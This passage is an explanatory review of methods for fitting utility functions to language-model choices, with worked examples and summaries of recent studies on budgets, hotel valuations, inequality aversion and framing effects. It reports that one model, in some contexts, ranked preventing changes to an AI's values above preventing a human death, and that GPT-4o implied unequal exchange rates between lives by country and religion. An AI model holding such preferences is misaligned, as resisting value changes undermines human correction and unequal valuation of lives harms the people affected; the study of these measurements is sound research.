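Usually, many utility functions fit a consistent set of choices. To settle on one, an experimenter chooses a formula with a few adjustable numbers, called parameters, and finds the values that best reproduce the choices. The formula matters as much as the data because it supplies the predictions for every choice that the experimenter didn't test.

### A formula for budget choices

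Economists often use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. For x doses and y seedlings, it is

U(x, y) = [a·xʳ + (1 − a)·yʳ]^(1/r)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much doses count relative to seedlings. The curvature r, at most 1, sets how easily one good can replace the other. These are the parameters α and ρ that Chen and colleagues estimated for GPT-3.5.

| Curvature | What a model with this function buys |
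|---|---|
| r = 1 | Only the good that gives more utility per dollar |
| r between 0 and 1 | Both goods, spending a larger share on a good when it gets cheaper |
| r = 0 | Both goods, spending the same share on each at any prices |
| r below 0 | Both goods, spending a smaller share on a good when it gets cheaper |

To fit the function, we need to know which bundle it predicts. At the best bundle, the last dollar spent on doses must add as much utility as the last dollar spent on seedlings, or the model could do better by moving a dollar across. An extra dose adds utility in proportion to a·x^(r−1), and an extra seedling in proportion to (1 − a)·y^(r−1), so

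a·x^(r−1) / p_A = (1 − a)·y^(r−1) / p_B

where p_A is the price of a dose and p_B the price of a seedling. Rearranging gives the ratio of doses to seedlings:

x/y = [(a/(1 − a)) × (p_B/p_A)]^(1/(1 − r))

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

ln(x/y) = s·ln(a/(1 − a)) + s·ln(p_B/p_A), where s = 1/(1 − r)

The slope s is the elasticity of substitution that gives the function its name. A slope of 2 means that when doses become 1 percent cheaper relative to seedlings, the model buys about 2 percent more doses per seedling. GPT-3.5's curvature of about 0.49 in the risk task corresponds to a slope of 1.95.

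In the running example, the model bought 60 doses and 20 seedlings in budget 1, then 30 doses and 40 seedlings in budget 2.

| | ln(p_B/p_A) | ln(x/y) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 1 | ln 2 = 0.69 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| Budget 2 | ln 0.5 = −0.69 | ln 0.75 = −0.29 |

Both columns differ by ln 4 between the two rounds, so the slope is 1 and r is 0. At equal prices, the line passes through ln 3 − ln 2 = ln 1.5, so a/(1 − a) = 1.5 and the weight on doses is 0.6. The formula for U is undefined at r = 0, but as r approaches 0 it approaches x^0.6 × y^0.4. A model with this function spends 60 percent of its money on doses whatever the prices.

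The fitted function also gives an exchange rate between doses and seedlings. One more dose is worth (a/(1 − a)) × (y/x)^(1−r) seedlings, which here is 1.5 × y/x. With equal amounts of both, a dose is worth 1.5 seedlings. With 60 doses and 20 seedlings, it is worth only half a seedling, because the model already has plenty of doses.

A line fits any two points perfectly, so these two choices can't show whether the CES function is right. The estimates also depend heavily on each choice. If the model had bought 32 doses and 36 seedlings in budget 2, r would be −0.14 and the weight on doses 0.64. With 25 rounds, the experimenter can fit the line by least squares and see how far the choices scatter around it.

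### Zeros and wrong formulas

If the model buys only doses in some round, x/y has no finite value and the round can't be used to fit the line. Dropping such rounds removes the model's strongest responses to price. Replacing the zero with a small number is also a problem, because the number is arbitrary and can determine the slope. For 100 doses and no seedlings, replacing the zero with 0.1 gives ln(x/y) = 6.9, while 0.001 gives 11.5. It's better to fit the spending shares directly, with a method such as the Tobit model that treats a zero as a choice that reached the limit.

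Many zero allocations are also evidence against the CES function. When r is below 1, the function never predicts them, because the value of an extra seedling, measured in doses, grows without limit as the number of seedlings approaches zero.

A wrong formula can be harder to notice when the choices contain no zeros. Suppose a model always buys 40 doses first, perhaps to protect the staff of a clinic, and then splits the remaining money equally. It would buy 70 doses and 15 seedlings in budget 1, and 45 doses and 10 seedlings in budget 2. A sensible utility function fits these choices, so they pass GARP. But the CES fit has a slope of only 0.03, which implies that the model would buy about 4.6 doses per seedling almost regardless of price. With 1,000 dollars at budget 1's prices, the fitted function predicts 700 doses and 150 seedlings, but the model would buy 520 doses and 240 seedlings.

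The error arises because the CES function assumes that a richer buyer wants goods in the same proportions as a poorer one. Varying the budget as well as the prices would reveal the error.

Limits on the parameters can also cause errors. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) uses the CES function as a test problem and allows only values of r between 0 and 1. This would be a bad restriction for language models because it excludes any model that spends a smaller share of its budget on a good when the good gets cheaper. The running example is at the edge of the allowed range.

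### Choices between listed options

Many outcomes, such as a change in the law, don't come in quantities or have natural prices. To measure how a language model values them, experimenters usually ask it to choose between two described outcomes, then fit a random-utility model to many such choices.

The most common version is the logit model. If V_A and V_B are the utilities of the options without the random noise, and P_A and P_B are the probabilities of choosing them, then

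ln(P_A/P_B) = V_A − V_B

If a model picks A over B 73 percent of the time, A's utility is 1 unit higher than B's. This follows from the formula that turns token scores into probabilities, applied to two options at a temperature of 1.

Suppose an experimenter asks a model two questions several hundred times each.

| Question | Picks the doses | ln(P_A/P_B) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 doses or 10 seedlings? | 73% | 1 |
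| 10 doses or 20 seedlings? | 38% | −0.5 |

If each dose adds d to utility and each seedling adds s, the answers give two equations:

10d − 10s = 1
10d − 20s = −0.5

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 10s = 1.5, so s is 0.15 and d is 0.25. A dose is therefore worth about 1.67 seedlings (0.25/0.15).

This calculation gives only relative values. Adding 5 to the utility of every option would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The size of the coefficients also depends on how random the answers are. If the experimenter halved the temperature, the model would pick the doses 88 and 27 percent of the time, and both coefficients would double. Their ratio would stay the same, so a dose would still be worth 1.67 seedlings. A model with large coefficients may have strong preferences or may just answer less randomly, and we can't tell which from its choices.

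When one of the attributes is a price, the ratio becomes a willingness to pay. If an extra point in a hotel's review score adds 2 to utility and each extra dollar subtracts 0.01, the model will pay up to 200 dollars for the point. This calculation is unreliable when the price coefficient is close to zero, because a small error in the coefficient can then produce an enormous dollar figure.

The Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, draws the utility of each outcome from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ:

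P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If two means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the language model picks the outcome with the higher mean 76 percent of the time. If one standard deviation is 3, this falls to 62 percent. The Thurstonian model can therefore describe a language model that is more erratic about some outcomes than others, but it needs an extra parameter for each outcome. Adding a constant to every μ, or doubling every μ and σ, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so only relative values matter, as with the logit.

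### What models will pay for a better hotel

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) provides the largest set of dollar valuations. Kireyev fitted logit models to hotel bookings by 28 language models from eight providers. The main analysis used 1,800 choices, each between two real New York hotels and presented in both orders at a temperature of zero. The prompt listed each hotel's price, star rating, review score and other features, and gave no hint of what the user wanted. Each time a hotel appeared, a program drew a new price from that hotel's usual range, so the same hotel appeared at different prices.

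Five small models picked whichever hotel came first 88 to 100 percent of the time, so Kireyev didn't estimate their preferences. For 20 of the others, the effects of price and review score were clear enough to calculate a willingness to pay for one more point on the ten-point review scale. Kireyev used the logarithm of price, which makes a dollar matter less on an expensive room, and so calculated the figure at a reference price of 250 dollars:

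willingness to pay = (review coefficient / size of the log-price coefficient) × $250

| | Log-price coefficient | Willingness to pay for one review point |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.02 | $107 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −5.71 | $68 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | −5.68 | $119 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.75 | $139 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −4.56 | $222 |

The figures ranged from 68 dollars for Gemma 2 9B to 1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. Models from the same family also differed a lot, with GPT-5.4 Nano at 500 dollars and the full GPT-5.4 at 107. These differences affected what users would have spent. Given the same choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of 247 dollars a night and Phi-4 Mini at 393.

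More capable models had larger coefficients overall, but willingness to pay was unrelated to capability. Kireyev describes the capable models as more decisive. That description needs some care, because the models ran at a temperature of zero and so weren't choosing at random. The noise in the logit model mostly stands for factors its formula leaves out, such as the neighbourhood, so a model with firm preferences about neighbourhoods could look indecisive.

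The dollar figures depend heavily on the formula. With price entered directly instead of as a logarithm, the gap between the highest and lowest valuations grew from 16-fold to 31-fold, though the ranking of the models barely changed. Neither formula fitted better overall. Of the 21 models that clearly preferred lower prices, the logarithm fitted ten better, the plain price fitted ten better, and one was a tie.

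The figures are also rates for small improvements, so extending them to a whole review point can give absurd results. Under the logarithmic formula, GPT-5.4 would pay up to 134 dollars extra for a full point on a 250-dollar room, while Phi-4 Mini would pay about 18,000 dollars extra. The most expensive room in the experiment cost 1,650 dollars, so it seems better to read Phi-4 Mini's result as a sign that price barely affected its choices.

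The valuations also depended on the prompt. In a follow-up with six models, asking Phi-4 Mini to reason before answering cut its valuation from $1,020 to $147. Telling the models to book for a value-conscious client raised all six valuations, which is unexpected if the instruction was meant to make them economise. The models' ranking was fairly stable across these changes, so PriceBench is better evidence of which models favour quality over price than of how many dollars they would pay.

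The models also seem to value quality more than people do. The median for the models was 269 dollars per review point, while the estimates Kireyev collected from studies of human bookings and hotel prices ranged from zero to about 61 dollars. He suggests that models may pay more because the money is imaginary. The comparison is rough because the human studies didn't use the same choices.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found a difference in the same direction in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, which reused the design of an earlier survey of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. They gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro 240 choices between rooms that varied in view, floor, price and four other features. The models were generally willing to pay more than the guests. Their valuations rose when they were told that the user was a business traveller or had picked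 expensive rooms before, and fell when the user was described as a student on a tight budget.

Reusens and colleagues also tried four smaller models but couldn't get usable estimates from them. Some picked the first room whatever it offered, and some choices implied a preference for higher prices. These results, along with PriceBench's exclusion of five models, suggest that researchers should check for position effects before calculating any valuation, because the logit formula will produce a ratio even when a model's choices don't depend on what the options offer.

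### Exchange rates between lives

An experimenter may want to compare outcomes that, unlike hotel rooms, have almost no features in common. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted Thurstonian utilities to 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they would prefer, presented each pair in both orders, and generally sampled ten answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1.

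500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only some of the pairs. Their program first compared each outcome with a few randomly chosen others and fitted rough utilities. It then repeatedly picked new pairs of outcomes that had similar utilities and had not been compared often, and refitted the utilities after each batch. For the same number of questions, this method predicted choices more accurately than picking pairs at random.

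The largest models had contradictory preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in less than 1 percent of triples of outcomes. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately for larger models.

To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives, N, in each outcome and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a·ln N + b

They then found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves had equal utility. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same method implied that it would trade roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

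These ratios combine two things that are worth separating. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is

e^((b₁ − b₂)/a)

where b₁ and b₂ are the countries' values of b. Suppose the model's utility is 1.15 higher for saving a Japanese person than an American. If a is 0.5, the exchange rate is 10 to 1. If a is 1, so that the model responds twice as strongly to the number of lives, the same gap gives only 3.2 to 1. A model that pays little attention to numbers will therefore have extreme exchange rates even if its preference between countries is slight. It would help to report a alongside each rate, and to ask the model directly about ten American lives or one Japanese life. If the rate is right, the model should choose each about half the time.

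The wording of the question also affects what the rates mean. The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer, not whom it would save. News that ten people in a country have been saved from a disease may suggest that the disease is common there. The fitted utility would include that implication, so a ratio of utilities isn't necessarily the ratio of the values the model places on two lives.

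The fitting also has to handle answers that depend on the order of the outcomes. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, which the Thurstonian model treats as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues found that this averaging made the utilities considerably better at predicting left-out choices. This supports their view that always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, at least for the purpose of ranking outcomes.

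### Reading utilities from token scores

Buchanan and Foster read each open model's scores for the tokens "A" and "B" when it chose between two investments, instead of estimating probabilities from repeated answers. If a model favours whichever option comes first, the gap between the scores partly reflects position, so they presented each pair in both orders and took half the difference between the two gaps. For example, if "A" scores 1.5 higher than "B" in the first order and 0.5 lower after the swap, the investments account for a gap of 1 and position for 0.5.

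They then fitted the gaps to a utility function for an investment with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent:

V = μ − β·R, where R = μ² + σ²

A higher β means more risk aversion. A second parameter, κ, converts utility into token scores, so the scores for A and B differ by κ × (V_A − V_B).

Across the twelve models, β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. This difference is large enough to reverse the preference between an investment that returns 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 and one that returns 10 percent with a standard deviation of 30. Qwen's fitted utilities are 4.6 for the safer investment and 6.9 for the riskier one, and with its κ of 0.311 it would pick the riskier one about 67 percent of the time. Ministral's are 3.6 and −1.4, and with its κ of 0.098 it would pick the riskier one about 38 percent of the time.

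For the seven open models, the function explained 89 to 98 percent of the variation in score gaps, a close fit for a formula with two parameters. However, β describes only choices of this kind, and adding a clearly worse third option often changed the relative scores of the first two.

The most convincing check used a model whose preferences the experimenters had set. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the score gaps implied by a chosen β, then estimated β from choices that weren't in the training data. With a target of 0.0045 they recovered 0.00456, and with a target of 0.0001 they recovered 0.000087. Both estimates are more than three standard errors from their targets, so statistical noise alone doesn't explain the differences, but they are too small to matter for most choices. The method can therefore recover a preference of this form when a model has one, but because the training and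 the estimation used the same formula, the check can't show that a model without this training has preferences of this form.

For closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Buchanan and Foster had to estimate β from sampled answers. They presented 400 pairs of investments in both orders and sampled 20 answers per order, or 16,000 answers per model. A score gap estimated from 20 answers has a standard error of at least about 0.45, whereas an open model gives the exact gap in one run.

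### Do models dislike inequality?

The Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much open models dislike unequal payoffs. It used a version of the dictator game in which one player offers another a share of a pot of money. If the other player refuses, the first keeps everything, so a selfish player should offer nothing. Most of the models offered close to half.

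They fitted a utility function based on the work of the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

v(p) = (1 − p) − g·max(1 − 2p, 0) − h·max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share the model keeps. The parameter g measures its dislike of getting more than the other player, and h its dislike of getting less. Cook and colleagues added logit noise, restricted offers to multiples of 10 percent, and found the parameters that made the observed offers most likely.

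For most models, g was between about 1.5 and 3.7. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.17. Cook and colleagues compare these figures with human averages of roughly 0.42 for g and 0.49 for h, and conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are. They couldn't estimate parameters for Gemma 3, which always offered nothing in the basic game.

The high values of g are less informative than they look. Offering another 1 percent of the pot reduces the model's share by 1 percent of the pot but narrows the gap between the players by 2 percent, so utility is highest at an equal split whenever g is above 0.5. Without noise, a model with a g of 1.5 and a model with a g of 3.7 would both offer half. Their estimates differ because they offer less than half at different rates, and the values of g inferred from those rates depend on the assumption about noise.

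An equal split can also have other causes. The model Phi 4 explained an offer of 40 percent by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. This is a good reason in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but not in a game where a refusal leaves the model with the whole pot. Such an offer may come from confusing the two games. Offers also generally moved towards zero when Cook and colleagues described the same choice as a currency trade.

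The offer also depended on the model's role. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 44 percent of the pot when it played the person dividing it, but recommended offering about 1 percent when it advised that person. Reporting one value of g for the model without stating the role would therefore be misleading.

Budgets with different prices of giving, like those Andreoni and Miller used, would help separate these explanations. In the dictator game, every dollar given up is worth a dollar to the other player, so a habit of halving the pot and a dislike of inequality lead to the same offer. If each dollar given up were worth 3 dollars to the other player, a model that halved a pot of 100 dollars would keep 50 and the other player would receive 150. A model that equalised payoffs would give up only 25 dollars, leaving both players with 75.

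### Choosing between budgets and pairs

Splitting 100 whole points between two options gives at most 6.7 bits of information, while choosing one of them gives at most 1 bit. Even with no noise, an experimenter would need up to seven well-chosen pairwise questions to find the same split.

Noise widens the gap, because many pairwise answers are nearly predictable. In a logit model, the information from one answer is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of picking the first option. An answer with P = 0.95 carries about a fifth as much information as one with P = 0.5. Buchanan and Foster suggest a first round of varied pairs for rough estimates, then a second round focused on pairs whose options the language model values almost equally. Budgets lose most of their advantage when the experimenter can read token scores, since each pair then gives the exact value of P.

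Too little noise is also a problem for pairs. If the model in the earlier example always picked 10 doses over 10 seedlings and 20 seedlings over 10 doses, the logit coefficients would grow without limit, and the data would show only that a dose is worth between 1 and 2 seedlings. Asking the model to choose between 10 doses and 15 seedlings would narrow the range.

Budget estimates are more vulnerable than pairwise estimates to systematic mistakes. If a model consistently misreads the prices, repeating the question will not remove the error, and the fitted weight and curvature will reflect its faulty arithmetic. Pairwise choices require less arithmetic but are more exposed to position effects, so all the pairwise studies here except the basic design of Reusens and colleagues used both orders for every question.

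A CES fit needs outcomes that come in quantities and assumes a particular shape for the utility function. The Thurstonian model does neither, so it suits long lists of unrelated outcomes. But because it estimates each outcome's utility separately, it may rank $600,000 above $800,000 if the experimenter never compared them directly. It also can't give an exchange rate without a further assumption, such as the logarithmic curve that Mazeika and colleagues used.

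Experimenters can combine the methods by fitting a CES function to choices between pairs of bundles. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* sets up its test problem this way, with bundles of up to 100 units of each good, and aims to choose each question to make the answer as informative as possible. Its simulated participants rate how strongly they prefer one bundle over the other. For a language model, a plain choice would be better, since a rating is partly a self-reported preference.

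For a few goods with natural units, such as doses and seedlings, budgets seem the better starting point, with some pairs to check the fit. The function fitted to the running example, x^0.6 × y^0.4, implies that the model prefers 50 doses and 30 seedlings to 60 doses and 20 seedlings. The first bundle was too expensive in both budgets, so neither choice tested this directly. If the model picked 60 doses and 20 seedlings when offered the pair in both orders, that would show that the fitted function doesn't carry over from budgets to pairs.

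## Measuring how much wording and context change the choices

The utility functions fitted so far predict choices from prices and the budget alone. But choices may also depend on the prompt's wording, the order of the options, the answer format and any surrounding task. If they do, a function fitted under one prompt may be wrong under another.

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, provide a notation for this problem. Let c(B, f) be the bundle that a model buys from budget set B under frame f. Fitting a single utility function assumes that

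c(B, f) = c(B, g)

for every budget set B and any two frames f and g. If the model's answers vary between conversations, the assumption is that the frame doesn't change how often it gives each answer.

### A perfect score can hide an effect of wording

Suppose the experimenter rewords the prompt about doses and seedlings but keeps the prices and budgets the same. The model now buys 33⅓ of each good in both budgets.

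| | Bought, original wording | Bought, new wording | Spent on doses, original | Spent on doses, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 1 | (60, 20) | (33⅓, 33⅓) | $60 | $33 |
| Budget 2 | (30, 40) | (33⅓, 33⅓) | $60 | $67 |

All four choices together still have a CCEI of 1. In budget 1, both bundles cost exactly 100 dollars, so the model counts as indifferent between them under GARP. The function min(A + 2B, 2A + B), which fitted the original two choices, gives all these bundles a utility of 100. With these two budgets, a wording change could move spending on doses in budget 1 to any amount from 33⅓ to 100 dollars without violating GARP.

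Adding budgets makes the test stricter, but it can still miss the effect of wording. Suppose the model maximises x^0.6 × y^0.4 under the original wording and always buys equal quantities under the new one. When both goods cost 1 dollar, it buys 60 doses and 40 seedlings under the original wording. When a dose costs 0.50 dollars and a seedling 1.60, it buys about 47.6 of each under the new wording. Each bundle would cost less than the 100-dollar budget at the other's prices, so these choices violate GARP. But adding these two budgets to the first two lowers the CCEI only to 0.95, which still meets the usual cutoff.

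Salant and Rubinstein show that this problem is general. If each frame makes someone apply a different ranking, a researcher who ignores the frames may be unable to distinguish the resulting choices from those of a person with one ranking and some ties. These ties needn't mean indifference. In one of their examples, a person takes the first good-enough item on a list. If we ignore the order of the list, the person seems indifferent between all the good-enough items, but would still do better if the best ones came first.

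### Which changes count as frames

Some changes to a prompt aren't frames, because they give the model a good reason to choose differently. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest identifying frames by asking whether a condition would still mean the same thing if someone else made the choice. A car's colour would, so it is a feature of the car rather than a frame. The order in which a buyer saw the cars is a frame because it concerns only the act of choosing.

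When a model chooses on a user's behalf, we can ask whether a change in wording or context would give a careful human assistant a reason to choose differently. Swapping the order of two options wouldn't, but learning that the user is a student would. Many of the experiments below fall between these two cases, so an effect of context isn't always a mistake by the model.

### Splitting the variation into price, wording and noise

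To measure the effect of wording, the experimenter can present identical budgets under each wording and repeat each combination in new conversations. The amount spent on doses then has five parts:

spending = overall average + price effect + wording effect + interaction + noise

The interaction is the part of the wording's effect that differs between budgets. In the example, suppose repeated answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 5 dollars.

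| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 69.4 | 37% |
| Wording | 25.0 | 13% |
| Interaction of wording and price | 69.4 | 37% |
| Noise | 25.0 | 13% |

Average spending is 55 dollars overall, 60 under the original wording and 50 under the new one. Both wording averages are 5 dollars from the overall average, so the variance due to wording is 25. The averages for the two budgets are 46.67 and 63.33 dollars, each 8.33 from the overall average, so the variance due to budget is 69.4. After removing these two effects, each of the four combinations of wording and budget still differs from the overall average by 8.33 dollars, and this difference is the interaction.

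Here the interaction between wording and budget matters more than the average effect of wording. The new wording moved 27 dollars away from doses in budget 1 and 7 dollars towards them in budget 2, because it changed how the model responds to prices. The averages alone would show only a shift of 10 dollars away from doses.

With few repetitions, the other three figures include some of the noise, which a standard analysis of variance can correct for. At a temperature of zero there may be no noise, so even a trivial effect of wording would look statistically significant. Comparing the effect of a change of context with the effect of ordinary paraphrases is more useful than testing for significance. The experimenter also needs more than two wordings, since the difference between two is a poor estimate of how much the model's choices vary across wordings in general.

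When the model chooses between two options, four prompts are enough to separate its preference from the effects of order and labels. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) used a grid of this kind to separate a model's liking for a word from the effects of the word's position and of a label calling it recent. For doses and seedlings, the log odds of choosing the doses might be:

| Doses listed | Doses labelled | Log odds |
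|---|---|---|
| First | A | 1.9 |
| First | B | 1.1 |
| Second | A | 0.5 |
| Second | B | −0.3 |

The average log odds, 0.8, measure the preference for doses. The average is 1.5 when the doses come first and 0.1 when they come second, so being first adds 0.7 and being second subtracts 0.7. By the same calculation, the label A adds 0.4 and B subtracts 0.4.

### Order and labels

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave 30 models choices between short-term and long-term options. It measured how often each model made the same choice after the two options swapped places, and after their labels changed from a and b to x and y. A model answering at random would make the same choice about half the time, but one that always picked the first option would never make the same choice after a swap. A figure well below 50 percent is therefore a sign of position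 bias, not just noise. The paper calls the bias catastrophic when the figure is below 10 percent.

A model's position bias depends on the wording of the prompt, so researchers can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that models seemed to favour the first option more strongly when prompts were written as commands, and may favour the second when sentences contain parentheses, at least in choices between words. If a model favoured the first of two names under a particular prompt, it was also likely to favour the first of two cities. Experimenters should therefore present the options in both orders under every wording.

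Mazeika and colleagues interpreted a model that always answers "A" as indifferent between the outcomes. Prices can test this by measuring how strong the bias is, because an indifferent model should switch as soon as the first option becomes slightly worse. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, offered models pairs of otherwise identical products and raised the price of one. For the models most sensitive to price, being listed first was worth at most 3.2 percent of the price, which fits indifference fairly well. It was worth 14 percent for GPT-4o mini and more than 80 percent for Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that those last two models were hardly comparing the products.

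### Permission to abstain

Most experiments require the model to pick an option even if it has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of letting 24 models also answer "equal preference" or "depends". They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways. For the stated ranking, each model compared the values directly, two at a time. For the revealed ranking, it chose between actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

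When the models had to choose an option in both tasks, the correlation varied widely across models. Letting them abstain from the direct comparisons raised it for most models, including from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could also abstain in the dilemmas, it fell to around zero or below for many models.

The increase probably comes from removing close calls. Models abstained in 48 to 100 percent of the direct comparisons, so many of their forced answers had been weak or arbitrary. The later fall is harder to interpret because Mahajan and colleagues left abstentions out of the rankings, and some models abstained in nearly every dilemma, which left very few choices to rank. A correlation near zero may therefore reflect a lack of data rather than a conflict between a model's stated preferences and its behaviour.

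Budget experiments have the same problem, since a model with no preference between doses and seedlings still has to give an exact split. An experimenter could ask the model, in separate conversations, whether it considers several splits equally good. If it usually does, a large effect of wording on its allocations is less surprising.

### Answer format

Answer format can change the strength of a preference. When GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs of twelve tasks, the ratings fitted to their choices had the same signs in free text as in a structured format that required a choice, but some differed substantially in size. In free text, both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, which made those ratings much less certain. Free text also let the models reason before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format.

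Input format also affects the choices. Buecheler and colleagues tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. A claim that a product was a best-seller with over 10,000 customers was worth 2 percent of the price to Jev when it received the product descriptions as text, and 10.8 percent when it received them as structured data.

These results resemble those of Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5 became less consistent when they restated the prices. They also agree with Buchanan and Foster's finding that how options are presented affects the strength of a preference more than the ranking.

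### The task around the question

Models usually make choices while doing another task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested the choices five models made while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and when they had no task. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy.

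Trhlik and colleagues tested whether each model's choices on each trait differed between each pair of contexts, which gave 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 37 percent of them. The figure for Llama 3.3 70B alone was also 37 percent. When they ran the same test on that model across paraphrases and temperatures, its choices differed significantly in only 10 percent of comparisons for paraphrases and 5 percent for temperatures. A study that checks only paraphrases could therefore conclude that a model's preferences are stable when they change with context.

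They also repeated the utility measurements of Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes. The broad ranking barely changed between contexts (the average correlation was 0.96), but 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. In the school essay context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. With no task, it did so for none.

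Exchange rates were less stable than rankings. For the typical pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Part of this gap would appear even if context had no effect, because five noisy estimates of the same rate would still differ. Exchange rates are also ratios of utilities, so they become very unstable when the denominator is close to zero. This may explain why the largest rate was more than 20 times the smallest for a tenth of the pairs. Still, an exchange rate measured in one context is not precise enough to apply in another.

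The version with no task wasn't a neutral baseline either. Only the Reddit post produced rankings that differed more from the rest. All five models also ranked richer countries higher in the version with no task than they did on average.

It's less clear that these effects are inconsistencies. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what a Reddit user would say, and Trhlik and colleagues didn't separate changes in the model's preferences from changes in its prediction of what the user expects. The distinction may not matter much for predicting behaviour, but it matters for claims about the model's values.

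### Shopping cues

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) gave 12 models a choice between the standard and premium versions of each of 100 products. Before each choice, a sentence suggested either pleasure or practicality. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version after a pleasure cue as after a practical one.

Many of the cues, however, gave the model a good reason to change its choice. One pair described a shopper either considering an upgrade or making a routine replacement "without overpaying", and an assistant should respond to that difference. The strongest cue, which described the purchase as a treat rather than an ordinary purchase, raised the premium choice rate by 248 percent. The pair closest to a pure frame had the smallest effect, 36 percent. It changed only whether the shopper paid with a gift card or from a checking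 account, and the shopper kept any unspent money either way. Even this isn't quite a pure frame, because money on a gift card is harder to spend elsewhere.

The models still responded sensibly to prices and quality. Doubling the relative price of the premium version reduced the share of premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised it by 44 points. The cues affected these responses less predictably. Pleasure cues made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as a theory of human choice predicts, in only 26 percent of combinations of model and cue. An experimenter therefore can't correct for context by adding a fixed amount to the utility of the premium product.

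Cues also had their largest effects when the model was nearly indifferent without them, which is a reason to measure those effects in money instead of by how often a cue changes a choice. Buecheler and colleagues did this for sentences that a seller might add to a product description. They raised the price of the product whose description included the sentence until the model chose it only half the time. The table shows some results for GPT-4o and headphones.

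| Added sentence | Chosen at equal prices | Worth, as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral fact | about 100% | 2.0% |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 72% | 22.3% |

In the price test, the best-seller claim was worth about six times as much as the neutral fact. This difference doesn't show at equal prices, because GPT-4o nearly always chose the product that had either one.

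The last row shows the clearest effect of wording. GPT-4o would pay 22 percent more for a product when the description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it than when it said that 1 out of 10 returns it. Claude Sonnet would pay 7.6 percent more, and Llama 3.3 70B would pay the same for both. Restating a number doesn't always matter, since GPT-4o was indifferent between a percentage and the equivalent fraction.

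Like the hotel valuations, these figures depend on how strongly a model responds to price. Nova Micro would pay more than twice the price for the product that buyers keep, mainly because it barely responded to prices. When two identical products differed in price by 10 percent, it chose the more expensive one 44 percent of the time. Even for GPT-4o, rephrasing the task changed the value of strong cues by up to about 8 percentage points, so the rough sizes are more reliable than the exact percentages.

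### Imaginary budgets and real tools

A model may also handle an abstract budget differently from one it spends while working. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) includes four versions of the same allocation problem. In the abstract version, the model sees 60 balls in eight colours, one at a time, and can keep at most three. Each ball it keeps earns a point, as does every later ball of the same colour. Three of the colours are common, so it's best to wait until a colour repeats before keeping a ball of that colour.

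In the other versions, eight types of maths problem replace the balls. The model claims a type of problem without solving it, claims it by writing code that nobody tests, or writes a script that has to work. The table shows how often the models used part of their budget on a type or colour the first time it appeared.

| | Balls | Claim a problem type | Write untested code | Write a working script |
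|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

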